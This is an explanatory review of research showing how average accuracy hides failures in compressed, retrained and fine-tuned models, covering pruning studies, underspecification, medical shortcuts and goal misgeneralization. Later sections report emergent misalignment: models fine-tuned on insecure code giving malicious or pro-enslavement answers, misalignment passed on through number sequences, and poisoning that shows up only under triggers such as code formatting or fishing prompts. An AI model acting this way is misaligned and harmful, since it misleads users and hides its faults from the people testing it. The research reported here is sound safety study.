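The espresso example is real, but the vote counts are invented. The workshop version also shows pictures whose classification changed after pruning, one from mashed potato to ice cream and another from bathtub to cucumber. In other cases both populations were wrong, as with a picture labeled "cloak" that the dense networks usually classified as a gas mask and the pruned networks as a breastplate. Pruning sometimes helps, and in two of the five CelebA photographs in the workshop paper, the pruned networks identified blond hair that the dense ones had missed.

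At 90% sparsity, 5,136 ImageNet images are PIEs, slightly more than a tenth of the test set. The dense networks' top-1 accuracy is 39.81% on these images, compared with 81.20% on a sample without PIEs and 76.75% on the whole set. Pruning therefore changes the usual answer mostly on images that the dense networks often got wrong. About 60% of their answers on PIEs were already wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy.

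Many of those wrong answers were near misses. The dense networks' top-5 accuracy on the same PIEs is 78.90%, so for about four in ten of them the correct label ranked second to fifth. This is what one would expect if compression mainly changes answers with small margins. The pattern is stronger under mild pruning, with dense accuracy of only 26.21% on the PIEs at 30% sparsity.

### Two thousand PIEs without much compression

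The most puzzling count in the ImageNet table is the 2,019 PIEs for the 16-bit networks, which is more than pruning 30% of the weights produces. Rounding a 32-bit weight to 16 bits changes it by at most about 0.05%, unless the weight is extremely small, and the 16-bit networks' average accuracy differs from the dense networks' by only 0.03 points.

The appendix does not explain this, but the study's design suggests a reason. Hooker and colleagues write that they independently trained a population of 30 networks for each compression method. The 16-bit networks would then have been trained separately from the dense ones, not made by rounding them. Some images would change their modal label between any two such populations, even without compression.

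Suppose 60% of all networks trained in a certain way would label an image "rock crab" and the other 40% would label it "fiddler crab". Two random groups of 30 networks would have different modal labels about 24% of the time, with ties broken at random, because the minority answer sometimes wins within a group. With an 80 to 20 split, this would happen less than once in a thousand times. Using the majority label of 30 networks therefore removes most of the effect of chance in training, except on images where the networks are almost evenly divided.

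On this reading, the 16-bit networks serve as a null comparison because the switch to 16-bit should not matter. Their results suggest that around 2,000 PIEs can be explained without compression damage. The counts for 30% sparsity (1,819), 50% sparsity (2,193) and the two 8-bit formats (2,093 and 2,193) are close to that. Only the counts for 70% sparsity (3,073) and 90% sparsity (5,136) clearly exceed it. Hooker and colleagues could have settled the question by comparing two separate populations of dense networks, but they don't report doing so.

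This problem affects the class-level results less, because Welch's test accounts for variation among networks. Under this test, 58 classes were affected in the 16-bit networks, about the number expected by chance, and more than twice the chance number were affected in both 8-bit formats. So there is good evidence that 8-bit quantization shifted some classes, but little evidence that it produced more PIEs than retraining would have.

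### Difficult images and wrong labels

To learn how PIEs look to people, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to examine 1,230 ImageNet images, about half of them PIEs, without telling them which were which. The volunteers answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the label accurately named an object in the picture, or whether three candidate labels were very close in meaning.

| What the volunteers saw | PIEs | Other images |
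|---|---|---|
| Label wrong or inadequate | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| More than one object | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Choice between closely related classes | 43.55% | 8.9% |
| Blur, overlaid text, black and white or similar | 13.72% | 14.37% |
| Abstract depiction, such as a painting | 5.76% | 3.43% |

The first row may be unreliable. One version of the paper gives 43.55% for PIEs in that row, the same number as for closely related classes, which looks like a copying error. The 8.9% for other images also appears in both rows. The paper describes PIEs as containing more corrupted images too, but its percentages show slightly fewer.

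One objection to these results is that part of the "loss" from compression is noise in the labels. If a photograph shows a paddle and a canoe and its label is "paddle", top-1 scoring counts the answer "canoe" as wrong, though it harms nobody. If the label is wrong, a pruned network that stops reproducing it has arguably improved. If the 20.05% rate holds for all the PIEs at 90% sparsity, about 1,000 of the 5,136 would have a wrong or inadequate label, and many others would have several defensible answers.

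Hooker and colleagues partly accept this. They suggest that a network uses some of its extra weights to represent unusual features that appear in few training images, and that compression hurts performance on images that are already rare or difficult. But they also ask whether the field has been building ever larger networks to solve a problem that cleaning the data would solve better. Memorising a mislabeled image of a crab takes up capacity that compression may be able to remove without losing anything useful.

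The objection weakens PIE counts as a measure of harm more than it weakens the criticism of averages. Wrong labels cannot explain the compressed networks' errors on the images of espresso and mashed potato, which had the right label and which the dense networks classified correctly. But wrong labels could contribute to the class-level shifts, since some classes probably have worse labels than others. To rule this out, the volunteers would have had to check the labels class by class, and 1,230 images across 1,000 classes are far too few for that.

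Evidence from medicine does not settle the question either. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, trained 30 networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and pruned them to various sparsities. An X-ray can show several diseases at once, so there is no single modal label to compare. They therefore averaged the predictions of the dense networks and of the 90% sparse networks separately, measured how similarly the two averages ranked the diseases in each image, and called the 5% of images with the least agreement PIEs. Because this definition fixes the number of PIEs in advance, the study can only show what kinds of images they are.

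Six radiologists each examined 40 of these X-rays, half of them PIEs. They fully agreed with the label for 55% of the PIEs and 57.5% of the other images, a difference that chance could easily produce. They also rated PIEs as slightly poorer in quality and harder to diagnose, but neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that radiologists perceived all three differences. If experts dispute the labels of more than 40% of the ordinary images, bad labels are common throughout the dataset and do not distinguish PIEs from other images.

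However, the five rarest diseases appeared between 3 and 15 times as often in the same PIEs as in other images. Holste and colleagues conclude that PIEs might be valuable hard cases that deserve more weight in training, or noisy examples that a developer should ignore. The disagreement between two sets of networks does not show which description fits a given X-ray.

### Who loses in CelebA

Classifying hair colour in CelebA is a better test of harm to groups of people, because the photographs are labelled by sex and age. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker and colleagues used this task to test whether compression makes existing bias worse. Their uncompressed networks already failed to identify most blond men as blond. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, and blond women make up 14%.

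Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The table shows error rates by group, with the dense networks' rate before each arrow and the pruned networks' rate after it. A false positive is a person without blond hair the network classifies as blond, and a false negative is a blond person it classifies as not blond. All rates are averages over 10 networks.

| Group | All errors (%) | False positives (%) | False negatives (%) |
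|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.30 → 6.61 | 2.73 → 3.08 | 22.03 → 29.57 |
| Men | 2.37 → 2.95 | 0.93 → 1.39 | 62.65 → 67.92 |
| Women | 7.15 → 8.92 | 4.12 → 4.39 | 19.09 → 26.78 |
| Younger people | 5.17 → 6.23 | 2.59 → 2.67 | 21.35 → 28.57 |
| Older people | 5.73 → 7.78 | 3.18 → 4.32 | 24.47 → 33.13 |
| Younger men | 2.28 → 2.47 | 0.81 → 0.86 | 60.45 → 66.02 |
| Older men | 2.50 → 3.73 | 1.12 → 2.25 | 66.87 → 71.53 |

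Hooker and colleagues emphasise the false positive rate, which rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women in relative terms. In percentage points, the increases are about 0.46 for men and 0.26 for women, or roughly one extra mistake for every 220 men and every 380 women without blond hair. The relative increase for men is so large mainly because their rate started so low. Even after pruning, men's false positive rate is less than a third of women's.

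The false negative rate, by contrast, rose more for women, by 7.7 points (a 40% relative increase) compared with 5.3 points (8%) for men. Total errors rose by almost the same proportion in both sexes, 24.5% for men and 24.7% for women. One can therefore use the same table to argue that pruning hurt men more, women more, or both equally.

The paper's explanation does not fit these numbers well either. Hooker and colleagues connect the rise in false positives among men to the scarcity of blond men in the training images. But only men without blond hair can be false positives, and the published error rates imply that they make up nearly 98% of the men in the test data. Errors on blond men, the scarce group, are false negatives, and these rose less than they did for blond women. Blond men still have by far the highest error rate, with two in three missed, but the rate was nearly the same before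 pruning.

The results by age support the paper's thesis better. Older people had higher error rates than younger people before pruning, and all three of their rates rose more after it, in percentage points and in relative terms. The false positive rate doubled among older men and barely changed among younger men. The paper does not report how much these rates vary from network to network, and some of the groups are very small. According to the workshop version, the test set of 19,962 images contains 62 blond older men, so the rise in their false negative rate from 66.87% to 71.53% amounts to about three people.

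### Finding the affected images without group labels

Developers often lack the labels for a table like the one above, because labeling is expensive and records of people's sex and age raise privacy concerns. Hooker and colleagues propose having a person inspect the images on which the dense and compressed networks disagree. In this paper they call these images Compression Identified Exemplars, or CIEs, because the method applies to quantization as well as pruning.

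They define two versions. A modal CIE is a PIE under a new name, an image whose most common answer changes. The other version, taxicab CIE, gives every image a score for how far the whole vote has moved. If $b_i$ dense networks and $v_i$ compressed networks give answer $i$, the distance is

$$d_T=\sum_i |b_i-v_i| .$$

The following example uses three imaginary photographs and 10 networks of each kind.

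| Photograph | Dense vote (blond : not blond) | Compressed vote (blond : not blond) | Modal CIE? | Taxicab distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 : 4 | 4 : 6 | Yes | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| B | 10 : 0 | 6 : 4 | No | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| C | 9 : 1 | 1 : 9 | Yes | 8 + 8 = 16 |

Photograph A is a modal CIE although the vote count shifted by only two, which could easily be due to chance in training. The modal definition misses photograph B, where the dense networks were unanimous but four of the ten compressed networks disagree with them. The taxicab distance ranks B above A and C above both. An auditor with time for 200 images can also take the 200 with the largest distances, but can't choose the number of modal CIEs, which depends on the networks.

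The ranking does find hard images. At 90% sparsity, the networks' overall accuracy on CelebA is 94.07%, but it drops to 62.35% on the tenth of the images with the largest taxicab distances and to 50.10% on the top hundredth. These figures imply that the top tenth contains over 60% of all the mistakes, so an auditor could see most of the errors by looking only there. Underrepresented attributes are also more common among CIEs than in the whole dataset, and the workshop version found the same for blond older men. The method doesn't require a list of attributes to look for, so an auditor could notice a combination such as "older and male and blond" that no one had thought to check.

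The modal counts for CelebA are harder to trust. The paper reports 3,229 modal CIEs at 90% sparsity, which would be 16% of the test images, and 50.41% accuracy on them. Mistakes on those images alone would come to 8% of the test set, but the networks' total error was only about 6%, so the count and the accuracy cannot both describe the same test set.

In the proposed audit, a domain expert would look through the top-ranked images, work out what they have in common, and decide whether the compressed model is acceptable. Hooker and colleagues also suggest using the flagged images to clean up a dataset, or having the system pass them to a person instead of classifying them. Because the method does not need labels, a developer could in principle apply it to photographs from the place where people will use the model and catch some failures that the test set does not cover. The method does not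 work on training images that every network has learned perfectly, because the networks do not disagree about them.

The paper did not test the audit with real experts. It also did not compare the taxicab ranking with rankings that need less computation, such as sorting images by the margin of a single dense network, which might pick out many of the same hard cases. The method requires training two populations of networks, 60 in all with the numbers used here. That is practical for a small classifier of hair colour, but no one trains a large language model 30 times to audit its compressed copy. A developer with one original and one copy can still list the answers that differ, but has no majority vote to filter out those that were nearly tied to begin with.

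## The same argument for models that were never compressed

Training the networks separately was probably enough to make Hooker and colleagues' 16-bit networks disagree with the dense ones on about 2,000 images. If so, equal accuracy is weak evidence that any two models behave alike, compressed or not. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) by training the same model many times and comparing the resulting models on unusual data.

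### Many models with one score

A training pipeline is everything that goes into producing a model: the training data, the network design, the training program and its settings. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. Write $R(f)$ for the average error of model $f$ on the training distribution, and $\mathcal{F}$ for the models the pipeline chooses from. The models with near-equal held-out results are then

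$$\mathcal{F}^*=\Big\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ R(f)\approx\min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}R(g)\Big\}.$$

Underspecification is harmless if all the models in $\mathcal{F}^*$ also behave alike in use. If they don't, arbitrary details determine which one the developer gets. One such detail is the random seed, a number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

The paper's simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, $\beta$ is the number of people an infected person infects per day when nobody is immune, and $D$ is the number of days the infection lasts. Early on, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. The values $\beta=0.5$ and $D=5$ give a rate of 0.3 per day, and so do $\beta=0.35$ and $D=20$. Both fit the first weeks equally well, but the first pair implies that about 23% of the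 population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 58%. Holding out some of the early days as a test set would not show which pair is right, because both predict those days correctly.

Nobody can write down the equivalent pairs for a neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They ran the same pipeline repeatedly, usually changing only the seed, and confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores. Then they gave every model a stress test, a set of inputs that probe a behaviour that matters in use. If all the models do equally badly, the cause is probably a mismatch between the training data and the task, which they call a structural failure. If some do well and others badly, the pipeline is underspecified.

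For vision, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset. The stress tests used altered ImageNet images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

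| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

With a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the best and worst of 50 copies will typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images. Their ordinary accuracy did not predict which copies would do better. Accuracy on the line is little help here, because it relates models of very different accuracy, and these copies all have nearly the same ordinary accuracy. The spread depends heavily on the test, though. On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 copies scored within a fraction of a point of one another, although any two of them disagreed on about half the images there and on 16% of the ordinary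 ImageNet images.

The language experiments used BERT, which Google pretrained on Wikipedia and books. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the pretraining with five seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 copies scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to someone named by profession, and measured how closely a model's preference for "she" or "he" followed the actual share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the copies. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among models of different kinds, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the kind of model. The correlation was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a developer could have picked a copy with a weak gender shortcut without losing accuracy, but would have had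 to test for the shortcut to find one.

The medical evidence is more limited. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set, but there were only 287 such images. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied in accuracy by skin type, and sampling noise could explain the variation for three of the four types tested.

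Most of these are coverage failures, since the standard test sets contain no pixelated photographs and no images from the new camera. But any gap between skin types is an aggregation failure, because those patients were in the ordinary test set and scoring each type separately could have revealed it.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The widest differences between copies appeared in a slightly earlier study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained weights, and only the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples varied. Their accuracy on MNLI's held-out pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

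In ordinary text, a second sentence made up of words from the first often follows from it. A model can therefore score well by checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. The HANS test distinguishes this strategy from using grammar by including many pairs in which the words match but the second sentence does not follow from the first. The table shows the copies' accuracy on five constructions of this kind, where guessing would give 50%.

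| Construction | Example of a false implication | Lowest (%) | Mean (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9 | 33 | 67 |
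| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0 | 1 | 4 |

When the subject and object were swapped, one copy of the model was wrong every time and another was right 66% of the time. This is underspecification, and a developer who knew about it could train several copies and keep the best. Retraining would not have helped with passive sentences, because all 100 copies got almost all of them wrong.

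These are coverage failures. If swapped sentences had made up even 5% of the MNLI test pairs, those pairs alone could have spread the copies' scores by 3.3 points, but the actual spread was 1.2 points. Comparing individual answers on MNLI would not have revealed much either. Two copies agreed on an average of 93.1% of the held-out pairs, and every copy answered 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly.

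D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger version of BERT and again found that MNLI accuracy was almost uncorrelated with HANS accuracy (rank correlation 0.07). *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarises later work on McCoy and colleagues' models. That work found that the copies that used grammar and the copies that matched words had ended up in separate regions of weight space, so training had apparently led to two distinct solutions with the same score.

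### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes hidden stratification, in which a class contains several kinds of case that the labels do not distinguish, and a model does much worse on some than on others. The best-known example is collapsed lung (pneumothorax), where a chest drain reveals that a case has been treated.

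Medical studies usually report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A published pneumothorax classifier had an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the cases it missed and found that many of the patients had no chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. He then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without, so the model ranked an untreated patient below a healthy one 23% of the time, compared with 6% for a treated patient.

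(The three figures do not quite fit together. If both groups were compared with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC would be $0.8\times0.94+0.2\times0.77\approx0.91$, so the calculations may have used somewhat different sets of images.)

This is an aggregation failure, because the untreated patients were in the test set. Weighting by frequency is also clearly wrong here, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and is usually out of danger. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that the pattern is common in medicine, since serious disease tends to be rarer than mild disease.

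Their other examples are less alarming. A hip-fracture model detected 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four of them. A model for bone and joint X-rays did badly on degenerative disease, but many of those labels were wrong, and the authors doubt that the misses would matter to patients. It is still hard to know which groups to check. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures often do not correspond to the information in the patient records developers have.

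### Recognising the hospital

The drain is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what the model is supposed to detect. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a less visible one. The researchers trained networks to detect pneumonia using chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from Indiana as an external test set. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

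A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined AUC can be higher than both because it also compares patients across hospitals. Based on the published rates, about 73% of all pairs of a sick and a healthy patient combine a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH, and a model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. To check this, Zech and colleagues ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

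Networks could easily learn such a rule. One trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other regions also revealed the hospital.

To show that the difference in rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets with the same overall amount of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between the hospitals.

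| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC, new X-rays from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the shortcut became more useful, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score fell. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the scores in the last column are imprecise, but the drop from the held-out score to the Indiana score was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets and absent in the balanced one.

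The study contains both kinds of failure. The gap between 0.931 and the scores within each hospital is an aggregation failure, which anyone could find by splitting the test set by hospital. The drop to 0.815 in Indiana is a coverage failure. The held-out score made the combined network look better than it was, but training on both hospitals was not necessarily a mistake, because the network still did better in Indiana than networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725).

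Unlike the copies of BERT, these networks scored higher on held-out data by using the shortcut. This is the structural kind of failure, and picking the copy with the best held-out score would probably make it worse. Performance can also drop without a change of hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.76 for a COVID-19 classifier on its original test data and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution that extended almost a year later.

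### The agent that ran past the coin

The models so far gave wrong labels, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed a similar failure in systems that act, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent (a network that chooses moves) to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level.

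A program generates the levels, so new ones are always available for testing, and the trained agent did well on them. Then Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually without collecting the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but acts as if it had been rewarded for something else. Here it acted as if it had been rewarded for moving right, which had earned exactly the same reward as reaching the coin throughout training.

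This is purely a coverage failure, so a million more levels with the coin at the right would not have exposed it. It also appeared consistently across random seeds, so comparing several copies would not have exposed it either. Varying the coin's position in training helped, but someone has to think of doing that first. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough.

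### Narrow training, broad change

The newest examples come from fine-tuned language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in early 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code, with no warning about the flaw. On held-out requests of the same kind, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, so by the usual standard it had learned its task.

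Betley and colleagues then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the answers for harmfulness. About 20% were misaligned, meaning that they did things like give malicious advice, praise Nazis or say that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. They call this emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show it, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code in examples where the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class.

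Held-out accuracy on the training task cannot detect this, because the test set contains only programming requests. The training data can look even more harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, reports that fine-tuning on number sequences written by a misaligned model can pass on the misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

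The effect has appeared in many models and with several kinds of data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on narrow medical, financial or sports data. But the measure needs a null comparison, and *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, provides one. After fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of a model's coherent answers counted as misaligned, and data about scatological preferences gave 4.5%. Some published rates for malicious data are no higher than that. Either harmless data can also cause some misalignment, which is the paper's interpretation, or the grader wrongly marks a few percent of answers as misaligned. Neither would explain a rate of 20% or 30%, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. *An Emergent Mirage*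 (2026) also reproduced the effect, but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data.

Emergent misalignment does not seem to be caused by unlucky seeds. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned one narrow task equally well without the broad damage, but did not find a good one. In this respect, emergent misalignment resembles the CoinRun agent more than the 100 copies of BERT.

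Once developers know about a failure like this, they can test for it, but the new test can have the same weakness as the old one. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of diluting the bad data with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o trained on a mix containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate on the same questions was 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answers as Python code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 helpful examples afterwards also left models that passed the standard test but failed when the prompt resembled code.

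Dubiński and colleagues also trained a model on recipes, and the only poisonous ones contained fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip instead. The researchers describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. However, harmful examples in real training data are likely to be a small part of a large mixture, and in these experiments, mixing harmful data with other data hid the problem from the standard test.

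Averages can also hide failures in models that were never compressed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could differ markedly in which behaviours had changed. Some models with low overall rates had large shifts in a single behaviour.

### How much do language models from one recipe differ?

BERT is very small by current standards, and defenders of held-out accuracy can reply that chance has less effect on large pretrained models. They can argue that, with enough text, the data determine nearly everything that matters, so training runs with different seeds should produce much the same model.

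Some evidence supports this. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models and found them largely stable, though the smallest models agreed least across seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much predicted next-word probabilities differ between seeds. Larger models diverged and then grew more alike again late in training, but the smallest never did. D'Amour and colleagues' vision results partly support this too. Two copies of the heavily pretrained BiT disagreed on 6% of ImageNet images, compared with 16% for ResNet-50, but all the BiT copies shared one pretraining run, which would make them more alike.

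Small test sets also exaggerate the variation between seeds. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller one's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was only 0.21. Since variances add, more than 90% of the variance was noise from the particular test examples. Most of the larger BERT's variation was real, however, because its fine-tuning was unstable. Its standard deviation was 2.24 points, and the estimate for an unlimited test set was still 2.08.

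The averages in this research can hide differences too. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained small language models with three seeds and compared their grasp of grammar across more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical construction and training set-up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but in a tenth of the combinations it was at least 0.16. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds differed most on rare words and on content words (unlike "the" or "of"). An average over ordinary text depends least on those words.

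Other measurements from 2026 suggest that fine-tuning can bring back variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that scores varied about twice as much as expected from sampling error on its 1,000-question test. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports two copies of a Turkish model with 151 million weights that scored 80.2 and 81.2 on helpfulness. One copy failed 30 times on a test of how it describes its own identity, and the other failed 59 times.

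Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. The largest in *PolyPythias* has 410 million weights, and nobody outside the leading companies can afford to pretrain a current model several times to compare the results. The trend with size supports the reply, at least for pretraining and common words, but only if it continues up to the size of current models.

Even if the reply is right, it covers only failures that vary between copies. Every copy failed in much the same way with the passive sentences, the hospital markers and the coin, so agreement between seeds would not have been reassuring. Emergent misalignment has so far been more common in more capable models. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker models, in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and in about 50% from the newer GPT-4.1.

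## Does compression fall hardest on rare and unusual inputs?

Many image classifiers keep most of their accuracy after losing half their weights. Hooker and colleagues suspect that a network uses much of this spare capacity for the long tail, the many kinds of example that each appear only a few times in the training data. They had found that images whose usual label changes after pruning (PIEs) more often show underrepresented attributes, and that pruned networks do worse on altered photographs. If they are right, compression should most harm performance on rare groups and on inputs unlike the training data. Later researchers tested both predictions, with mixed results.

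### Why pruning might hurt some groups more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical reason to expect uneven harm. They work with loss, the quantity that training minimises, which is high when a network gives the right answer a low probability. Write $\theta$ for the dense network's weights, $\bar\theta$ for the pruned ones (with zeros in place of the removed weights), and $J(\theta;D_a)$ for the average loss on the examples $D_a$ from group $a$. The group's excess loss is the amount that pruning adds:

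$$R(a)=J(\bar\theta;D_a)-J(\theta;D_a).$$

Tran and colleagues show that this cannot exceed a certain limit:

$$R(a)\le \|g_a\|\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\|+\tfrac12\,\lambda(H_a)\,\|\bar\theta-\theta\|^2+O(\|\bar\theta-\theta\|^3).$$

The factor $\|\bar\theta-\theta\|$ is the size of the change in the weights, which is the same for every group. The gradient $g_a$ describes how the group's loss changes as the weights move, and its length $\|g_a\|$ is the slope in the steepest direction. The Hessian $H_a$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and its largest eigenvalue $\lambda(H_a)$ is the greatest curvature in any direction. The last term is negligible if pruning moves the weights only a little.

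Suppose the weights move by 0.5. For a group with a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the limit is $0.1\times0.5+\tfrac12\times1\times0.25=0.175$. For a group with a slope of 0.6 and a curvature of 4, it is 0.8.

Small groups tend to have steeper slopes because of how training ends. Once the network has settled at a minimum, small changes to the weights no longer affect the average loss over all the training examples, so the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, must add up to zero. With two groups $a$ and $b$, this means

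$$g_b=-\frac{|D_a|}{|D_b|}\,g_a .$$

If group $a$ makes up 90% of the data, the gradient of group $b$ is nine times as long as that of group $a$. Changing the weights could still reduce the minority's loss, but it would raise the majority's loss, and the majority has nine times as many examples. Tran and colleagues checked the link between group size and gradient length by repeating one group's photographs up to 20 times in the training data. The gradient for men was initially longer than the gradient for women, but became shorter after enough repetition.

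Curvature depends on how many of a group's examples lie near the decision boundary, where the network is undecided between two answers. For a yes-or-no classifier that gives one answer the probability $p$, the limit on curvature contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. Groups with many examples near the boundary are therefore more sensitive to a change in the weights, for much the same reason that answers with small margins flip first.

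However, an upper limit does not prove that one group will lose more than another. In the example above, the first group's loss could rise by 0.15 and the second's by 0.05 without exceeding either limit. The argument about group size even allows for pruning to lower the minority's loss. With two groups, the gradients point in opposite directions, so a small change in the weights that raises one group's loss lowers the other's. Because the minority's slope is steep, its loss could rise or fall a lot depending on which way pruning moves the weights, and the bound ignores direction.

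The formula for group size also holds only for two groups. With three, the gradients of the two largest could cancel each other, leaving the smallest group with a gradient of zero. The formula also applies only to the training examples, and the gradients might not balance on new ones.

Tran and colleagues trained networks to classify ethnicity in UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 photographs of faces, and pruned them by different amounts. Accuracy on photographs of people labeled White, 42% of the collection, barely changed and even rose under heavy pruning. Accuracy on the category "Others", 7% of the collection, started much lower and dropped drastically. These results are averages over ten runs.

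In this experiment, the network predicted ethnicity, which also defined the groups, so another explanation is possible. A pruned network that guesses the most common label when it is unsure would get more White faces right and more of the others wrong. This would still harm the smaller groups, but the cause would be a preference for the common label, and the harm might not appear when the network predicts something other than the group.

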